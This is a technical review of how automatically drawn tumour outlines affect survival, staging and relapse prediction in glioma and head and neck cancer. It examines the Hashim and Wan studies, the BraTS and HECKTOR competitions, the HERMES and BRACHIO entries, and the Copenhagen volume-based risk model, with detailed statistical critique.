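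Random outline errors should not have reduced the performance of the stable features this much. If a risk score had an AUC of 0.70 on manual masks and an ICC of 0.75 between the two kinds of mask, its AUC on automatic masks would be about 0.68. For the AUC to fall to 0.55, the ICC would have to be below 0.1. Every feature in the filtered pool had an ICC above 0.75. A score can be less reliable than its features, as in the lung study by Zhovannik and colleagues, but a drop from above 0.75 to below 0.1 would be extreme.

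The refitting itself may be responsible. With 2,553 candidate features and about 139 training patients, many features will seem to predict survival by chance, and small changes in their values can alter which ones the software selects. The models trained on automatic and manual masks may therefore have used largely different features.

Sodonougbo, Schnieders and colleagues (2026), in *How Robust Are Prognostic Radiomic Features?*, showed that feature selection changes easily with the ranking method, even when the masks stay the same. They used three methods to rank 463 features from 705 patients with glioblastoma. The methods selected 99, 72 and 20 features, and only five features appeared in all three selections.

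One of the five was the number of separate pieces in the mask of the abnormal tissue around the tumour. Each increase of one standard deviation was associated with a 24% higher death rate. Patients with several lesions have more pieces and a worse outlook, but an algorithm can also produce more pieces by breaking up a single region. Refitting the model doesn't separate these two causes, and switching to software that fragments less would change a patient's risk score even if the tumour hadn't changed.

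### A locked score for untreated glioblastoma

Hashim and colleagues built their score using data from 494 glioma patients from San Francisco. It combines two shape features, three texture features from the contrast image and one texture feature from the FLAIR image. They then fixed the weights and applied the score to scans taken before surgery from 581 patients at the University of Pennsylvania.

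On automatic masks, the hazard ratio for death was 1.63 per point of the score (1.30 to 2.05). Resampling the patients 1,000 times gave a median hazard ratio of 1.65. The score's C-index was only 0.565, and adding the score to age, a tumour mutation and the extent of surgery raised the C-index from 0.626 to 0.632. The link with survival is statistically clear, but the score would help little in predicting how long a particular patient will live.

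A one-point increase in the score also raised the death rate much less than expected in the Pennsylvania patients. The score is the exponent in the Cox model, so if it had carried over perfectly, each point would have multiplied the death rate by e, or 2.72. The observed factor was 1.63, whose natural logarithm is 0.49, so the locked weights were about twice as large as they should have been for these patients. Differences in the outlines may have contributed, but so could different scanners or a score fitted too closely to the San Francisco patients.

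The team repeated the analysis with manual masks, which were available for only 145 of the 581 patients. The hazard ratio was 1.32, with an interval from 0.83 to 2.09. The dataset records a death for every patient, so the uncertainty should depend almost entirely on the number of patients. A quarter as many patients should make the interval twice as wide on the log scale, and it is 2.03 times as wide. The smaller sample is therefore enough to explain the wider interval.

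The small sample also limits what can be concluded from the lower hazard ratio. Even if the manual masks had worked as well as the automatic ones, with a true hazard ratio of 1.63, a study of 145 patients would have missed statistical significance almost half the time. Hashim and colleagues estimate that 350 to 400 patients would be enough to detect an effect of the size they observed. Judging by the width of their confidence interval, the number is closer to 800.

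A fair comparison needs the hazard ratio on automatic masks in the same 145 patients, which is not reported. Both the masks and the patients changed between the hazard ratios of 1.63 and 1.32, and chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

#### What "manual" means in this dataset

The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84, which Hashim and colleagues take as evidence that the score doesn't depend on the segmentation method. But the manual masks were derived from the automatic ones. Bakas, Sako and colleagues (2022) explain in *The University of Pennsylvania glioblastoma (UPenn-GBM) cohort* that they combined the outputs of three segmentation algorithms into one automatic mask per patient. Experts then produced the manual masks by reviewing the automatic masks of 232 patients and correcting them where necessary, so any error they overlooked is in both sets.

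A correlation of 0.84 between the risk scores is rather low for masks with a common origin. *Radiomics and Deep Learning Interplay for Predicting MGMT Methylation in Glioblastoma* reports a mean Dice score of 0.94 for the whole tumour between the automatic and corrected masks in the same dataset, so the corrections barely changed the whole outline. If the risk scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.84 would put about 18% of patients in a different risk group when the groups are split at the median. The correlation may be low partly because the risk score uses parts of the tumour, and the experts may have changed the borders of those parts more than the outer border.

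The same paper reports that corrected masks were better than automatic masks for predicting MGMT methylation, with a mean AUC of 0.64 against 0.53. The comparison covered 55 patients, only about eight of them in the test set. The corrected masks did better in 12 of 20 combinations of image type and tumour region, but a result at least this strong would happen about a quarter of the time if the masks made no difference. This evidence is too weak to count against the findings of Hashim and colleagues.

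Bakas and colleagues list survival times for 452 patients, but Hashim and colleagues analysed 581 and counted them all as deaths. Later updates to the dataset could explain the difference. If some of the 581 were alive at last contact, the hazard ratios would be unreliable for both manual and automatic masks.

### What separates the two results

The results conflict less than they seem to. Wan and colleagues compared manual and automatic masks in the same patients and found a loss of accuracy with the automatic ones. Hashim and colleagues showed that a locked score is still somewhat associated with survival on automatic masks, but they have no usable estimate of how well it would have performed on manual ones.

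Mask quality is probably the most important difference between the two studies. In the recurrent tumours, a network and a radiologist made separate outlines, which often differed on what was tumour. In the Pennsylvania data, one outline was an edited copy of the other, and the tumours were untreated and easier to see. The two studies can't separate the effect of treatment from the effect of how the manual masks were made, because only the treated tumours had independent outlines.

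Automatic masks can still be useful for some purposes after treatment. Hashim and colleagues also analysed 194 treated glioma patients from the University of Missouri, using masks from an automatic method. Each additional 10 mL of active tumour was associated with a 4.5% higher rate of progression (1.5% to 7.6%) after adjustment for age, tumour grade and two genetic markers. As in lung cancer, volume seems to remain predictive despite outline errors that make more delicate features unreliable, although there were no manual masks to compare with.

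Sample size also matters, because 154 patients are very few for selecting among 2,553 features. A six-feature score with locked weights needs no further feature selection, so it avoids some of the instability that refitting introduces.

### Survival prediction in the BraTS competitions

The annual Brain Tumor Segmentation (BraTS) competition, which provides the public scans that many glioma networks are trained on, used to include a survival task. Teams automatically outlined the tumour on scans from before surgery, then predicted whether each patient would survive less than 10 months, 10 to 15 months, or longer. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

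Wang, Dai and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Brain Tumour Segmentation and Biophysics-Guided Survival Prediction*, describe the entry that came second in the 2019 survival task. Their masks were good, with a mean Dice score of 0.88 for the whole tumour on the test set. They tried three survival models on 29 validation patients:

- Age alone classified 13 patients correctly (45%).
- Age with five radiomic features classified 14 correctly (48%), after reaching 73% on the patients used to train it.
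- Age with a single ratio, the width of the tumour core divided by the width of the whole abnormal area, classified 17 correctly (59%).

The team submitted the third model, which was right for 56% of the test patients. The ratio is calculated from the overall dimensions of two regions, so small errors in their borders should change it little. This may have helped the model, but its lead of three or four patients out of 29 could also be luck.

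The organisers dropped the survival task in 2021, and newer work on the old data has not clearly improved on earlier results. Patel, Rajput and colleagues (2026), in *Attention-Gated UNet Model for Semantic Segmentation of Brain Tumors and Feature Extraction*, trained a network that reached a Dice score of 0.900 for the whole tumour, and predicted survival from that network's internal values. Their model put 16 of the 35 test patients (45.7%) in the right survival group. The published results they list for the 2020 data range from 38% to 66%.

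These results suggest that accurate outlines are not enough for accurate survival prediction in glioma, but they provide little evidence about how much inaccurate outlines worsen it. The organisers kept the reference masks for the validation and test patients private, so the teams couldn't run their survival models on expert outlines of the same patients. The predictions were also close in accuracy to those from age alone, so bad outlines had little room to make them worse.

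## Head and neck cancer in the HECKTOR competitions

In the BraTS competitions, no team could run its survival model on expert outlines of the test patients' tumours. HECKTOR (HEad and neCK TumOR), a similar series for head and neck cancer, made this possible in 2021. It has run in 2020, 2021, 2022, 2025 and 2026 as part of MICCAI, a yearly conference on medical image computing. The organisers give every team the same training scans with expert outlines, then test the teams' programs on other patients, whose outlines and outcomes they keep private.

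All the patients had a PET/CT, which combines an FDG-PET scan and a CT scan. In the 2020 edition, participants only had to outline the primary tumour, and the organisers added survival prediction a year later.

### With and without expert masks in 2021

*Overview of the HECKTOR Challenge at MICCAI 2021* (Andrearczyk, Oreiller and colleagues, 2022) describes the 2021 competition, which used data from 325 patients with cancer of the oropharynx, the part of the throat behind the mouth. The training set had 224 patients from five hospitals and the test set had 101 from two, one of which supplied no training data. Task 1 was to outline the primary tumour. Task 2 was to predict progression-free survival, the time until the cancer grows, spreads or kills the patient, from the scans and clinical data. Task 3 was the same as Task 2, except that programs also received the expert outline of the primary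 tumour. The teams never saw these outlines because the organisers ran the programs for them.

The best C-index was 0.7196 in Task 2 and 0.6978 in Task 3. Andrearczyk and colleagues concluded that expert outlines were not crucial and that fully automatic methods might make them unnecessary in large studies, but the competition is weak evidence for this.

One reason is that the two winning scores came from different models. BioMedIA, the team that won Task 2, did not enter Task 3 because its method used no mask. It gave a neural network a box cropped from the merged PET and CT images and averaged the network's output with that of a Cox model based on clinical data. Fuller MDA, which won Task 3, had come second in Task 2.

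The test was also small, with only 40 patients whose cancer progressed. To estimate how well random guessing could do, Andrearczyk, Oreiller and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Head and Neck Tumor Segmentation and Outcome Prediction Relying on FDG-PET/CT*, simulated 82 random submissions, as many as the 17 ranked teams had made in Task 2. The best C-index among the 82 averaged 0.617 over 1,000 repetitions. This implies that the C-index of a single random submission has a standard deviation of about 0.048, so a score from this test has a margin of error of roughly ±0.09.

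Task 2 also drew more submissions than Task 3 (82 against 27). Each team could submit up to five times per task, and only its best result counted. By the same calculation, the best of 82 random submissions would beat the best of 27 by about 0.02 on average, which is as large as the gap between the two winning scores. Submissions from one team tend to be similar, so the real advantage was probably smaller. But when the organisers resampled the test patients 1,000 times, BioMedIA came first in Task 2 only half the time.

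A better comparison uses the six ranked teams that entered both tasks.

| Team | What changed in Task 3 | C-index, Task 2 | C-index, Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuller MDA | Expert mask added as an input | 0.694 | 0.698 |
| BAMF Health | Probably nothing | 0.660 | 0.660 |
| ia-h-ai | Probably nothing | 0.659 | 0.659 |
| UMCG | Expert mask used to extract the tumour | 0.645 | 0.637 |
| BCIOQurit | Not described | 0.612 | 0.490 |
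| Xuefeng | Expert mask replaced the automatic one | 0.551 | 0.509 |

Task 3 entrants could ignore the expert masks, and two teams seem to have done so. BAMF Health got its best results with its own automatic masks, and ia-h-ai got its best with a simple threshold on the PET scan. Each team scored the same in both tasks. Fuller MDA and UMCG compared an expert mask with no mask, and their scores differed by only +0.004 and −0.007.

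That leaves Xuefeng as the only team known to have run the same simple model on automatic and then on expert masks. The overview gives two C-indices for its Task 2 result, which used automatic masks: 0.551 in the table and 0.43 in the text. With expert masks the model scored about 0.51, so they either lowered the score by 0.04 or raised it by 0.08. All three scores are close to chance.

Twelve teams used their own Task 1 masks in some way for survival prediction, and those with more accurate masks did not tend to predict survival better. The rank correlation between mean Dice score and C-index across these teams is about −0.2, which suggests that outline errors were not the main obstacle. For example, BAMF Health had one of the best Dice scores (0.78) and a C-index of 0.660, while Qurit Tecvico had a Dice score of 0.68 and a C-index of 0.683. However, the teams' survival models differed in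 many other ways, which could hide a moderate effect of mask quality.

### What the expert outline leaves out

The ia-h-ai team, led by Starke, marked every voxel with a PET uptake value above 2.5. The resulting regions were larger than the expert outlines and would do badly in a segmentation contest, but models based on them consistently did better on the test patients than models based on the expert outlines.

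Andrearczyk and colleagues suggest that useful information lies outside the primary tumour, for example in cancerous lymph nodes. The experts deliberately left nearby nodes out of the reference masks because the task was to outline the primary tumour. A mask that wrongly includes a node gets a lower Dice score, but it may be a better input for a survival model. The reference mask defines the correct segmentation, but it may not be the best region for predicting progression.

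The rules experts follow when drawing outlines can also affect survival prediction. An earlier study by Fontaine and colleagues, which the organisers cite, found that outlines drawn to plan radiotherapy were poorly suited to radiomics, and that redrawing them improved the prediction of disease-free survival. The organisers therefore had experts redraw or check the original radiotherapy outlines before the competition.

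The primary tumour's size was also a weak predictor of outcome. Tumour volume alone had a C-index of 0.568 in the test patients, while BioMedIA's model based only on clinical data reached 0.66. Another team, Neurophet, raised its C-index from 0.64 to 0.65 by adding automatically measured volume to the clinical data. If a correct volume adds only about 0.01, a wrong one can't make predictions much worse unless the model gives it too much weight.

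The 2021 edition also made segmentation easier than it would be in a hospital. The organisers supplied a box, 14.4 cm on each side, that located the oropharynx in every scan, so programs didn't have to search the whole body. Nearly all the programs still failed on some patients. In one patient, most programs outlined a large lymph node instead of the primary tumour. In another, they outlined a bright area in the soft palate and missed the tumour lower down.

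### Larger test groups in 2022 and 2025

The 2022 edition had 524 training and 359 test patients, and its best C-index was 0.682 (Andrearczyk, 2023). The best aggregated Dice score was 0.788. This score adds up the overlaps and volumes of all patients before dividing, so large tumours dominate it. If a program's mask for a 40 mL tumour has the right volume and a Dice score of 0.9, but the program misses another patient's 2 mL tumour entirely, the mean Dice score is 0.45 and the aggregated score is 72/82, or 0.88. The 2022 score is therefore not comparable with the mean scores from 2021.

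For 2025, the organisers expanded the dataset to more than 1,100 patients from 10 centres and asked for relapse predictions. *HEad and NeCK TumOR (HECKTOR) 2025* (Saeed, Hassan and colleagues, 2025) reports a best mean Dice score of 0.75 and a best C-index of 0.66 among 15 final submissions. The best C-index has fallen from 0.72 to 0.68 to 0.66 over three editions, but the patients changed each time, so the fall doesn't mean the methods got worse. The winning score in 2021 was also probably due in part to the small test group.

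Survival models can also fail when the tumour outlines are good. In *BRACHIO*, De Maeyer, Dirks and colleagues (2026) mention a 2025 entry whose C-index fell from about 0.71 in cross-validation on the training patients to 0.53 on the test patients. The same program's segmentation held up, so outline errors can't explain the drop.

### One program for outline, stage and relapse in 2026

In 2026 each team had to submit a single program that outlines each patient's primary tumour (GTVp) and cancerous lymph nodes (GTVn), works out the T and N stages, and gives a risk score for relapse. The T stage describes the primary tumour and the N stage describes the lymph nodes.

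In the final ranking of HECKTOR 2026, segmentation counts for 25%, staging for 35% and relapse prediction for 40%. *Task & Evaluation* explains that segmentation has the smallest share because its performance already affects the later tasks. It also notes that finding too many or too few nodes directly changes the N stage.

The organisers use the seventh edition of the international staging rules. A single affected node of up to 3 cm on the same side as the tumour is N1, several nodes on that side are N2b, and any node over 6 cm is N3. The competition scores staging by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of patients staged correctly in each category, so rare stages count as much as common ones.

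#### HERMES and the lymph nodes

In *HERMES*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe an entry from the University of Colorado, which they developed on the 782 training patients using cross-validation. Thirty versions of a segmentation network each outline the tumour and nodes, and the program averages their outputs. The mean Dice score was 0.714 for the primary tumour and 0.688 for the nodes.

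The program then removes any detected node smaller than 500 mm³, about 1 cm across, and any whose peak PET uptake is below 2.5. The uptake rule raised the share of detected nodes that were real from 0.70 to 0.73 without changing the mean Dice score. The program still found an average of 0.3 nodes per patient among those with no affected nodes (stage N0).

To predict the N stage, Wang and colleagues calculated seven features from the node mask, including the number of nodes, the size of the largest and the total volume. They combined these with clinical data in a logistic regression. For comparison, they built another model with 30 ordinary radiomic features in place of these seven. They tested both kinds of features on automatic and reference masks.

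| Features, with clinical data | Balanced accuracy, automatic masks | Balanced accuracy, reference masks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 radiomic features | 0.691 (0.650 to 0.730) | 0.837 (0.811 to 0.860) |
| Node number and size | 0.720 (0.678 to 0.760) | 0.897 (0.871 to 0.919) |

With automatic masks, the radiomic model's performance fell by 0.15 and the node model's by 0.18. The models were refitted for this comparison, but refitting can't recover a node that the program missed. The node features match the staging rules more closely and give better results on both kinds of mask, but on automatic masks their advantage over the radiomic features is small enough to be due to chance.

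The results on reference masks are probably better than they would be in a hospital. De Maeyer and colleagues explain that the organisers had corrected the N-stage labels by applying the staging rules to the reference masks. A program that reads the same masks can therefore come close to reproducing the labels. The 0.18 gap mostly measures how often the automatic and reference masks differ in the number and size of the nodes. It is a weaker measure of how often a program would disagree with a radiologist who staged the patient independently.

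#### How HERMES predicts relapse

The relapse score averages the outputs of five models. Four are neural networks that analyse a patch of the PET and CT images, and the fifth is a Cox model that uses only clinical data. The program centres the patches on the middle of the mask, so the mask determines which part of the images the networks analyse. The paper's list of settings also includes a branch for the mask in the staging and survival networks, so the mask may influence the relapse score in other ways.

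The patches are cubes with sides of 9.6 or 11.2 cm, so small border errors hardly matter, but missing a whole node can. In the earlier worked example, the centre of a 5 mL node lay 5 cm from the centre of a 14.1 mL tumour. If the mask includes both, its centre is 1.3 cm from the tumour's centre, and the node just fits inside the smaller patch. If the mask misses the node, the patch is centred on the tumour and can cut off almost two thirds of the node. The larger patch would still contain most of it.

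In cross-validation on 727 patients, 148 of whom had a relapse event, the C-index for relapse prediction was 0.715 (0.672 to 0.757). Wang and colleagues did not run the relapse models on reference masks, so the effect of outline errors on relapse prediction cannot be estimated from their results. They replaced a radiomic Cox model with a clinical one that performed equally well, because radiomic features are sensitive to differences between scanners. This also made the relapse score less dependent on the mask.

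On the organisers' validation set, HERMES had a mean Dice score of 0.641, a balanced accuracy of 0.642 for the N stage and a C-index of 0.679. This set has only about 50 patients, so if a fifth relapsed, as in the training data, the C-index depends on about ten relapses. The paper predates the results of the final test, which has about 400 patients.

### BRACHIO and its two sets of masks

BRACHIO, an entry from the Belgian company Nuclivision and its academic partners, does have results from the final test. The team submitted two versions that differed in one of the two networks used for segmentation. Both had a mean Dice score of about 0.70 on 61 patients from the training hospitals, but did much worse on the final test, whose patients came from three centres, only one of which had contributed training data.

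| Version | Mean Dice score | N stage, balanced accuracy | T stage, balanced accuracy | C-index for relapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final | 0.541 | 0.643 | 0.396 | 0.6577 |
| Alternative | 0.468 | 0.520 | 0.421 | 0.6577 |

This is the best-controlled comparison in the competition series, because the patients and the staging method are the same and only the masks differ. The version with the better masks was 12 points more accurate for the N stage. On reference masks from the training patients, the node measurements gave a balanced accuracy of 0.964. A classifier that used the PET images without a mask scored only 0.278, so the program had only a poor alternative when the mask was wrong.

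Better masks did not improve T stage prediction. Balanced accuracy was only 0.399 on the training patients' reference masks, about the same as on automatic masks. T4, the most advanced category, depends on whether the tumour has invaded neighbouring structures, which its outline alone doesn't show. The organisers had also not corrected the T labels to match the masks.

#### Does the relapse score use a mask?

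To predict relapse, BRACHIO uses the automatic mask only to measure the volume of the primary tumour. Its network analyses flat pictures of the PET scan from four angles, each showing the brightest voxel along every line of sight. BRACHIO combines the resulting 384 numbers with 12 clinical values, including the tumour volume.

The two versions have the same C-index to four decimal places, which De Maeyer and colleagues attribute to the relapse model the versions share. This is a little surprising, because the two sets of masks should have produced different volumes for many patients. The model may give volume almost no weight, or both versions may have taken it from the same segmentation. It is unclear from the paper whether either explanation is right, so the identical scores don't prove that the model tolerates different masks.

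The team gave two reasons for not using masks to select parts of the image. It found that the network generalised better without them, and it wanted to keep its weak segmentation from affecting the relapse score. Its own cross-validation results are mixed:

- The submitted model, which did not use masks to select image features, had a mean C-index of 0.646.
- A similar model that did use tumour masks had 0.553.
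- Two simpler models that used tumour masks, without retraining the image network, had 0.675 and 0.688.

De Maeyer and colleagues submitted the model with the best survival prediction score on the organisers' 50 validation patients. It scored 0.889 on those patients but 0.658 on the final test. The test score was close to the cross-validation average, even though the Dice score had fallen sharply on the new hospitals. In the 2025 entry with the C-index of 0.53, the Dice score had held steady but survival prediction had worsened.

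### Counting nodes and ranking patients

The relapse models in HERMES and BRACHIO don't use the predicted stage, so an error in the N stage has no direct effect on the relapse score. This differs from the organisers' description of the three steps as a chain, in which the outline informs the stage and the stage informs the prognosis.

Mask errors can also change the node count much more than the nodal volume. Suppose a patient has one affected node 2 cm across, which makes the correct stage N1, and the program also marks a harmless spot 1 cm across on the same side, just large enough to pass HERMES's size filter. The Dice score for the nodes is still 0.94, but the program now counts two nodes and assigns stage N2b.

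The opposite error, joining two nodes into one, takes even fewer voxels. If two nodes, each 1.4 cm across, lie 1 mm apart, ten misplaced voxels of 1 mm³ between them are enough to join them. The Dice score is 0.998, but the program now finds a single node 2.9 cm long, and the stage drops from N2b to N1. BRACHIO has no minimum size for a node, so a single stray voxel in its mask adds one to the node count.

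The harmless spot increases the total volume of the nodes by only 12%, and the ten voxels increase it by 0.3%. If a relapse model gave nodal volume the same weight per log unit as the Danish model gives tumour volume, the spot would raise the patient's predicted hazard by about 5% and the ten voxels would raise it by less than 0.2%.

A 5% change in a patient's predicted hazard barely affects the ranking. In a test group of 400 patients whose log hazards have a standard deviation of 0.5, it would move a patient in the middle of the ranking past about 17 others. If 80 patients relapse, the C-index is based on well over 10,000 comparable pairs, so this one error would change it by less than 0.002. An N stage cannot be slightly wrong in this way, because the patient is either in the right category or not.

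A relapse model that used the number of nodes or the automatic N stage as a predictor would lose this protection. A model that relied heavily on nodal volume would also lose it if the program missed a large node.

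## Replacing manual tumour volume in a Copenhagen risk model

Tumour outlines have little influence on the relapse models in HERMES and BRACHIO, so these models provide little evidence about models that rely on a measured volume. A risk model from Rigshospitalet, a hospital in Copenhagen, relies on tumour volume, which doctors there had measured by outlining every tumour by hand. Kovacs and colleagues replaced the manual volume with one from a segmentation network, kept the other predictors and compared the results.

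Håkansson, Rasmussen and colleagues built the model in *A failure-type specific risk prediction tool* (2017) to help choose patients for experimental treatments. It used data from 560 patients with head and neck cancer and had seven predictors: the tumour's site, T stage, N stage, smoking, age, general fitness and tumour volume. Its AUC for local failure, meaning cancer in or near the original site after treatment, was 0.727, compared with 0.642 for stage alone. For distant spread, it was 0.707, compared with 0.588.

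Kovacs and colleagues analysed 540 of these patients, scanned between 2005 and 2012, and excluded the other 20 because their scans were missing or damaged. The segmentation network came from *Clinical Evaluation of Deep Learning for Tumor Delineation on 18F-FDG PET/CT* (Kovacs, Ladefoged and colleagues, 2024). It was trained on 835 scans from 2014 to 2019, so its training patients were different and their scanners newer. In 196 test patients it had a mean Dice score of 0.80, but in six its outline did not overlap the expert's at all. It performed worst on scans taken after surgery, when inflamed tissue also takes up the tracer. The study of 540 patients hardly tests this weakness because radiotherapy was their main treatment.

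The automatic and manual volumes measure different things. The network learned to copy nuclear medicine specialists' PET outlines, which contain only tissue that takes up the tracer. The manual volume is the gross tumour volume for radiotherapy planning. Doctors drew it using a PET outline as a guide, but also included parts of the tumour without visible tracer uptake.

### Competing risks

After treatment, 145 of the 540 patients had local failure, 57 had cancer that spread to distant organs, and 87 died with no sign of cancer. The remaining 251 had none of these events by their last contact. The three events are competing risks, because a patient who dies of a heart attack after six months can't have a local failure in the second year. An ordinary survival analysis would treat that patient as censored, as if a later local failure were still possible, and would overestimate the risk of local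 failure.

The Copenhagen model therefore consists of three Cox models, one for the rate of each event among patients who have had none of them yet. It combines them to get the risk of local failure by time t:

F(t) = ∫₀ᵗ S(u) · h(u) du

Here h(u) is the rate of local failure at time u, and S(u) is the chance of reaching time u without any of the three events. Suppose the yearly rates are 0.10 for local failure, 0.04 for distant spread and 0.06 for other deaths. The three-year risk of local failure is then 22.6%. Ignoring the other two events would give 25.9%.

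Volume is a predictor in the models for both local failure and distant spread, so an outline error affects the predicted local risk through both. In the worked example, a mask with its border 2 mm too far out overestimates the volume by 46%. This raises the predicted rate of local failure, but it also raises the predicted rate of distant spread, which leaves fewer patients in whom local failure can come first. The predicted local risk rises from 22.6% to 25.5%, compared with 26.1% if the error affected only the local model.

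### Testing for non-inferiority

A non-inferiority test starts from the assumption that the new method is worse than the old one by at least a margin set in advance. A small p-value is evidence that any loss is smaller than that margin.

The main outcome was the AUC for local failure at three years, with a margin of 0.05. Kovacs and colleagues based the margin on the uncertainty in the original analysis of the same patients, and argue that the dataset is too small to test a much tighter margin with adequate precision. They also consider 0.05 a small and acceptable loss in exchange for a volume that nobody has to draw. Doctors at the hospital usually finish the manual outline after specialists meet to discuss treatment, whereas the network can supply a volume before the meeting.

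The model's gain over stage was 0.085 for local failure, so an automatic version could lose more than half of it and still fall within the margin. The margin was also based on what the dataset could detect, and patients or doctors might not accept a loss that large.

Kovacs and colleagues also allowed the Brier score to worsen by 0.02. This score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for an event and 0 for none, so lower is better. This margin has a bigger problem because, for local failure, it is roughly as large as the model's whole advantage over predicting the same risk for every patient. About a quarter of patients had local failure within three years, so predicting 25% for everyone would score about 0.19, while both versions of the model scored 0.17. For distant spread, which about one patient in ten had by then, a constant prediction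 would score 0.09, the same as both versions.

The AUC results were:

| Outcome | Time | AUC, manual volume | AUC, automatic volume | p-value for non-inferiority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local failure | 1 year | 0.770 | 0.773 | 0.02 |
| Local failure | 3 years | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.02 |
| Local failure | 5 years | 0.709 | 0.699 | 0.19 |
| Distant spread | 1 year | 0.730 | 0.771 | <0.001 |
| Distant spread | 3 years | 0.708 | 0.736 | <0.001 |
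| Distant spread | 5 years | 0.727 | 0.722 | 0.20 |

The five-year results are inconclusive. The AUCs are still close, but the confidence interval for the automatic version runs from 0.607 to 0.791 for local failure. Kovacs and colleagues attribute the failed test to the small number of patients at five years.

Volume remained a significant predictor in both versions. For local failure, its hazard ratio per log unit was 1.57 (1.28 to 1.91) with manual volumes and 1.43 (1.19 to 1.71) with automatic ones. For distant spread, it was 2.35 (1.68 to 3.28) and 2.62 (1.90 to 3.62). The automatic volume may be no less informative about local failure despite its lower hazard ratio. Judging by the quartiles in the paper, automatic volumes are about a fifth more spread out on the log scale, so one log unit is a smaller step relative to the differences between patients. Adjusted for this difference in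 spread, the automatic hazard ratio of 1.43 becomes about 1.54.

### Much smaller volumes

The manual volumes were on average 31.7 cm³ larger than the automatic ones, and the rank correlation between them was 0.82. The median automatic volume was about half the median manual volume among patients at high risk of local failure (26.3 versus 52.2 cm³) and about a third among those at low risk (8.9 versus 27.0 cm³).

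Kovacs and colleagues did not require the manual and automatic volumes to match, because the two measure different tissue and they were testing whether the prediction holds up. That is reasonable for a refitted model, but the two volumes can differ greatly in one patient. The paper describes a 40-year-old smoker, scanned in 2005, with a cancer of the oropharynx linked to the human papillomavirus. His tumour measured 141.2 cm³ by hand and 29.0 cm³ automatically, so the Dice score can't have been above 0.34. He developed distant metastases 516 days after treatment.

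It is hard to tell how much of such a gap comes from a difference in definition and how much from tumour that the network missed. Specialists drew PET outlines for these patients at the time, and comparing the network's outlines with theirs would help to separate the two. The network probably did fail in some cases. In *External validation of deep learning-derived 18F-FDG PET/CT delta biomarkers*, Kovacs, Aznar and colleagues (2025) ran the same network unchanged on scans from Manchester, and a trainee oncologist rated 13 of 60 outlines as poor. One left out the base of the tongue, where the tumour was. But in two patients, the network marked a primary tumour that doctors had not yet found.

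### Objections to the comparison

In their October 2026 systematic review, Byun and colleagues checked the code published with the Copenhagen study. The code fits one model to the manual volumes and another to the automatic ones, then scores each on the patients used to fit it. The refitting is also visible in the published hazard ratios, because the one for cancer of the hypopharynx (the lowest part of the throat) changes from 5.01 to 4.40 although nobody's tumour site changed. Scoring a model on its training patients makes it look more accurate than it is. This probably has little effect on the difference between two similar models, but the study can't show how well either would do in new patients.

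Byun and colleagues also found that the test took its standard error from the confidence interval of the manual model alone, without estimating the uncertainty of the difference. The published numbers fit this. The manual model's three-year interval, 0.678 to 0.779, implies a standard error of 0.026. The automatic model was 0.051 above the margin, which is 1.98 standard errors and gives the reported p-value of 0.02.

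This flaw probably made the test too strict. Both AUCs come from the same patients, so the two estimates are correlated. If their correlation is ρ, the standard error of their difference is √(2(1 − ρ)) times that of one AUC. The shortcut is right if ρ is 0.5 and too cautious if ρ is higher, which is likely because the models share every predictor but one. With a ρ of 0.9, even the five-year comparisons would pass the test. Byun and colleagues recommend a better method, which is to resample the patients many times, refit both models each time and measure how much the difference in AUC varies.

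#### Who is in each risk group?

Kovacs and colleagues also split the patients into high- and low-risk halves. Both versions of the model gave the same three-year rates of local failure, 38.4% in the high-risk half and 12.4% in the low-risk half. These matching rates don't show that the same people were in each half. If 35 patients moved from the high-risk half to the low-risk half, 35 others moved the opposite way, and the same number in each group relapsed, the rates would not change.

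With a rank correlation of 0.82, many patients could still change risk group. If log volumes are normally distributed, about 19% of patients would be above the median on one measure and below it on the other. Fewer would change risk group, because the other predictors are unchanged. If volume and the other predictors contributed equally and independently to the risk score, about 13% would change group, or 70 of the 540. The paper compares the groups' rates and volumes but doesn't report how many patients changed group. Each version also used its own median risk as the cut-off, so half the patients were at high risk by definition. Kovacs and colleagues acknowledge that a clinic would choose its cut-offs to suit particular decisions.

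#### How much does volume contribute?

The other clinical variables may account for most of the model's predictive power. A patient with cancer of the hypopharynx has five times the local failure rate of one with a papillomavirus-linked oropharyngeal cancer. For volume alone to produce that difference, one tumour would have to be about 36 times as large as the other. If a model without volume had an AUC of 0.70 for local failure, almost any substitute for the manual volume, even a random number, would stay within the margin of 0.05.

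The study doesn't include a model fitted without volume. The original gain of 0.085 over stage doesn't show what volume adds on its own, because Håkansson and colleagues added it together with site, smoking and other variables. The model for distant spread is a better test, since volume has the largest hazard ratio in it and neither stage variable is significant. In that model, the automatic volume did at least as well as the manual volume at one and three years. This is the study's most persuasive result, though it depends on only 57 patients with distant spread.

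### Putting automatic volumes into the old model

Håkansson and colleagues published their model as an online calculator, and the segmentation network is publicly accessible for testing. A doctor could easily measure a tumour with the network and type the volume into the calculator. Checking this combination would require testing the model on automatic volumes without refitting it, which the Copenhagen study didn't do.

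The group medians give a rough estimate of the effect. In the manual model, a volume of 26.3 instead of 52.2 cm³ lowers the predicted rate of local failure by 27%, and 8.9 instead of 27.0 cm³ lowers it by 39%. If competing events are ignored, the calculator would predict a three-year risk of about 30% for the first group, in which 38% had local failure, and 8% for the second, in which 12% did. The predicted rates of distant spread would be even further off, about 45% and 60% too low, because volume has a larger weight there. The AUC might hardly change, since most patients would keep roughly the same rank.

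For the 40-year-old patient, using the automatic volume of 29 cm³ in the calculator would cut the predicted rate of distant spread to about a quarter of its value with the manual volume. His manual volume was larger than three quarters of those in the high-risk group, but a manual volume of 29 cm³ would be typical of the low-risk group. The refitted model would probably still count him as high risk, because 29 cm³ is an ordinary automatic volume for the high-risk group.

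A formula that converts automatic volumes to manual ones could remove most of the systematic gap, but it would work less well for unusual patients. For the man with an automatic volume of 29 cm³ and a manual volume of 141 cm³, a conversion based on the group medians would give only about 55 cm³. Testing the fixed model in new patients would show how common such cases are, as long as the test reported calibration and changes of risk group as well as the AUC. Kovacs and colleagues want the results confirmed at several hospitals with modern scanners, but have not planned a dedicated study of the substitution.

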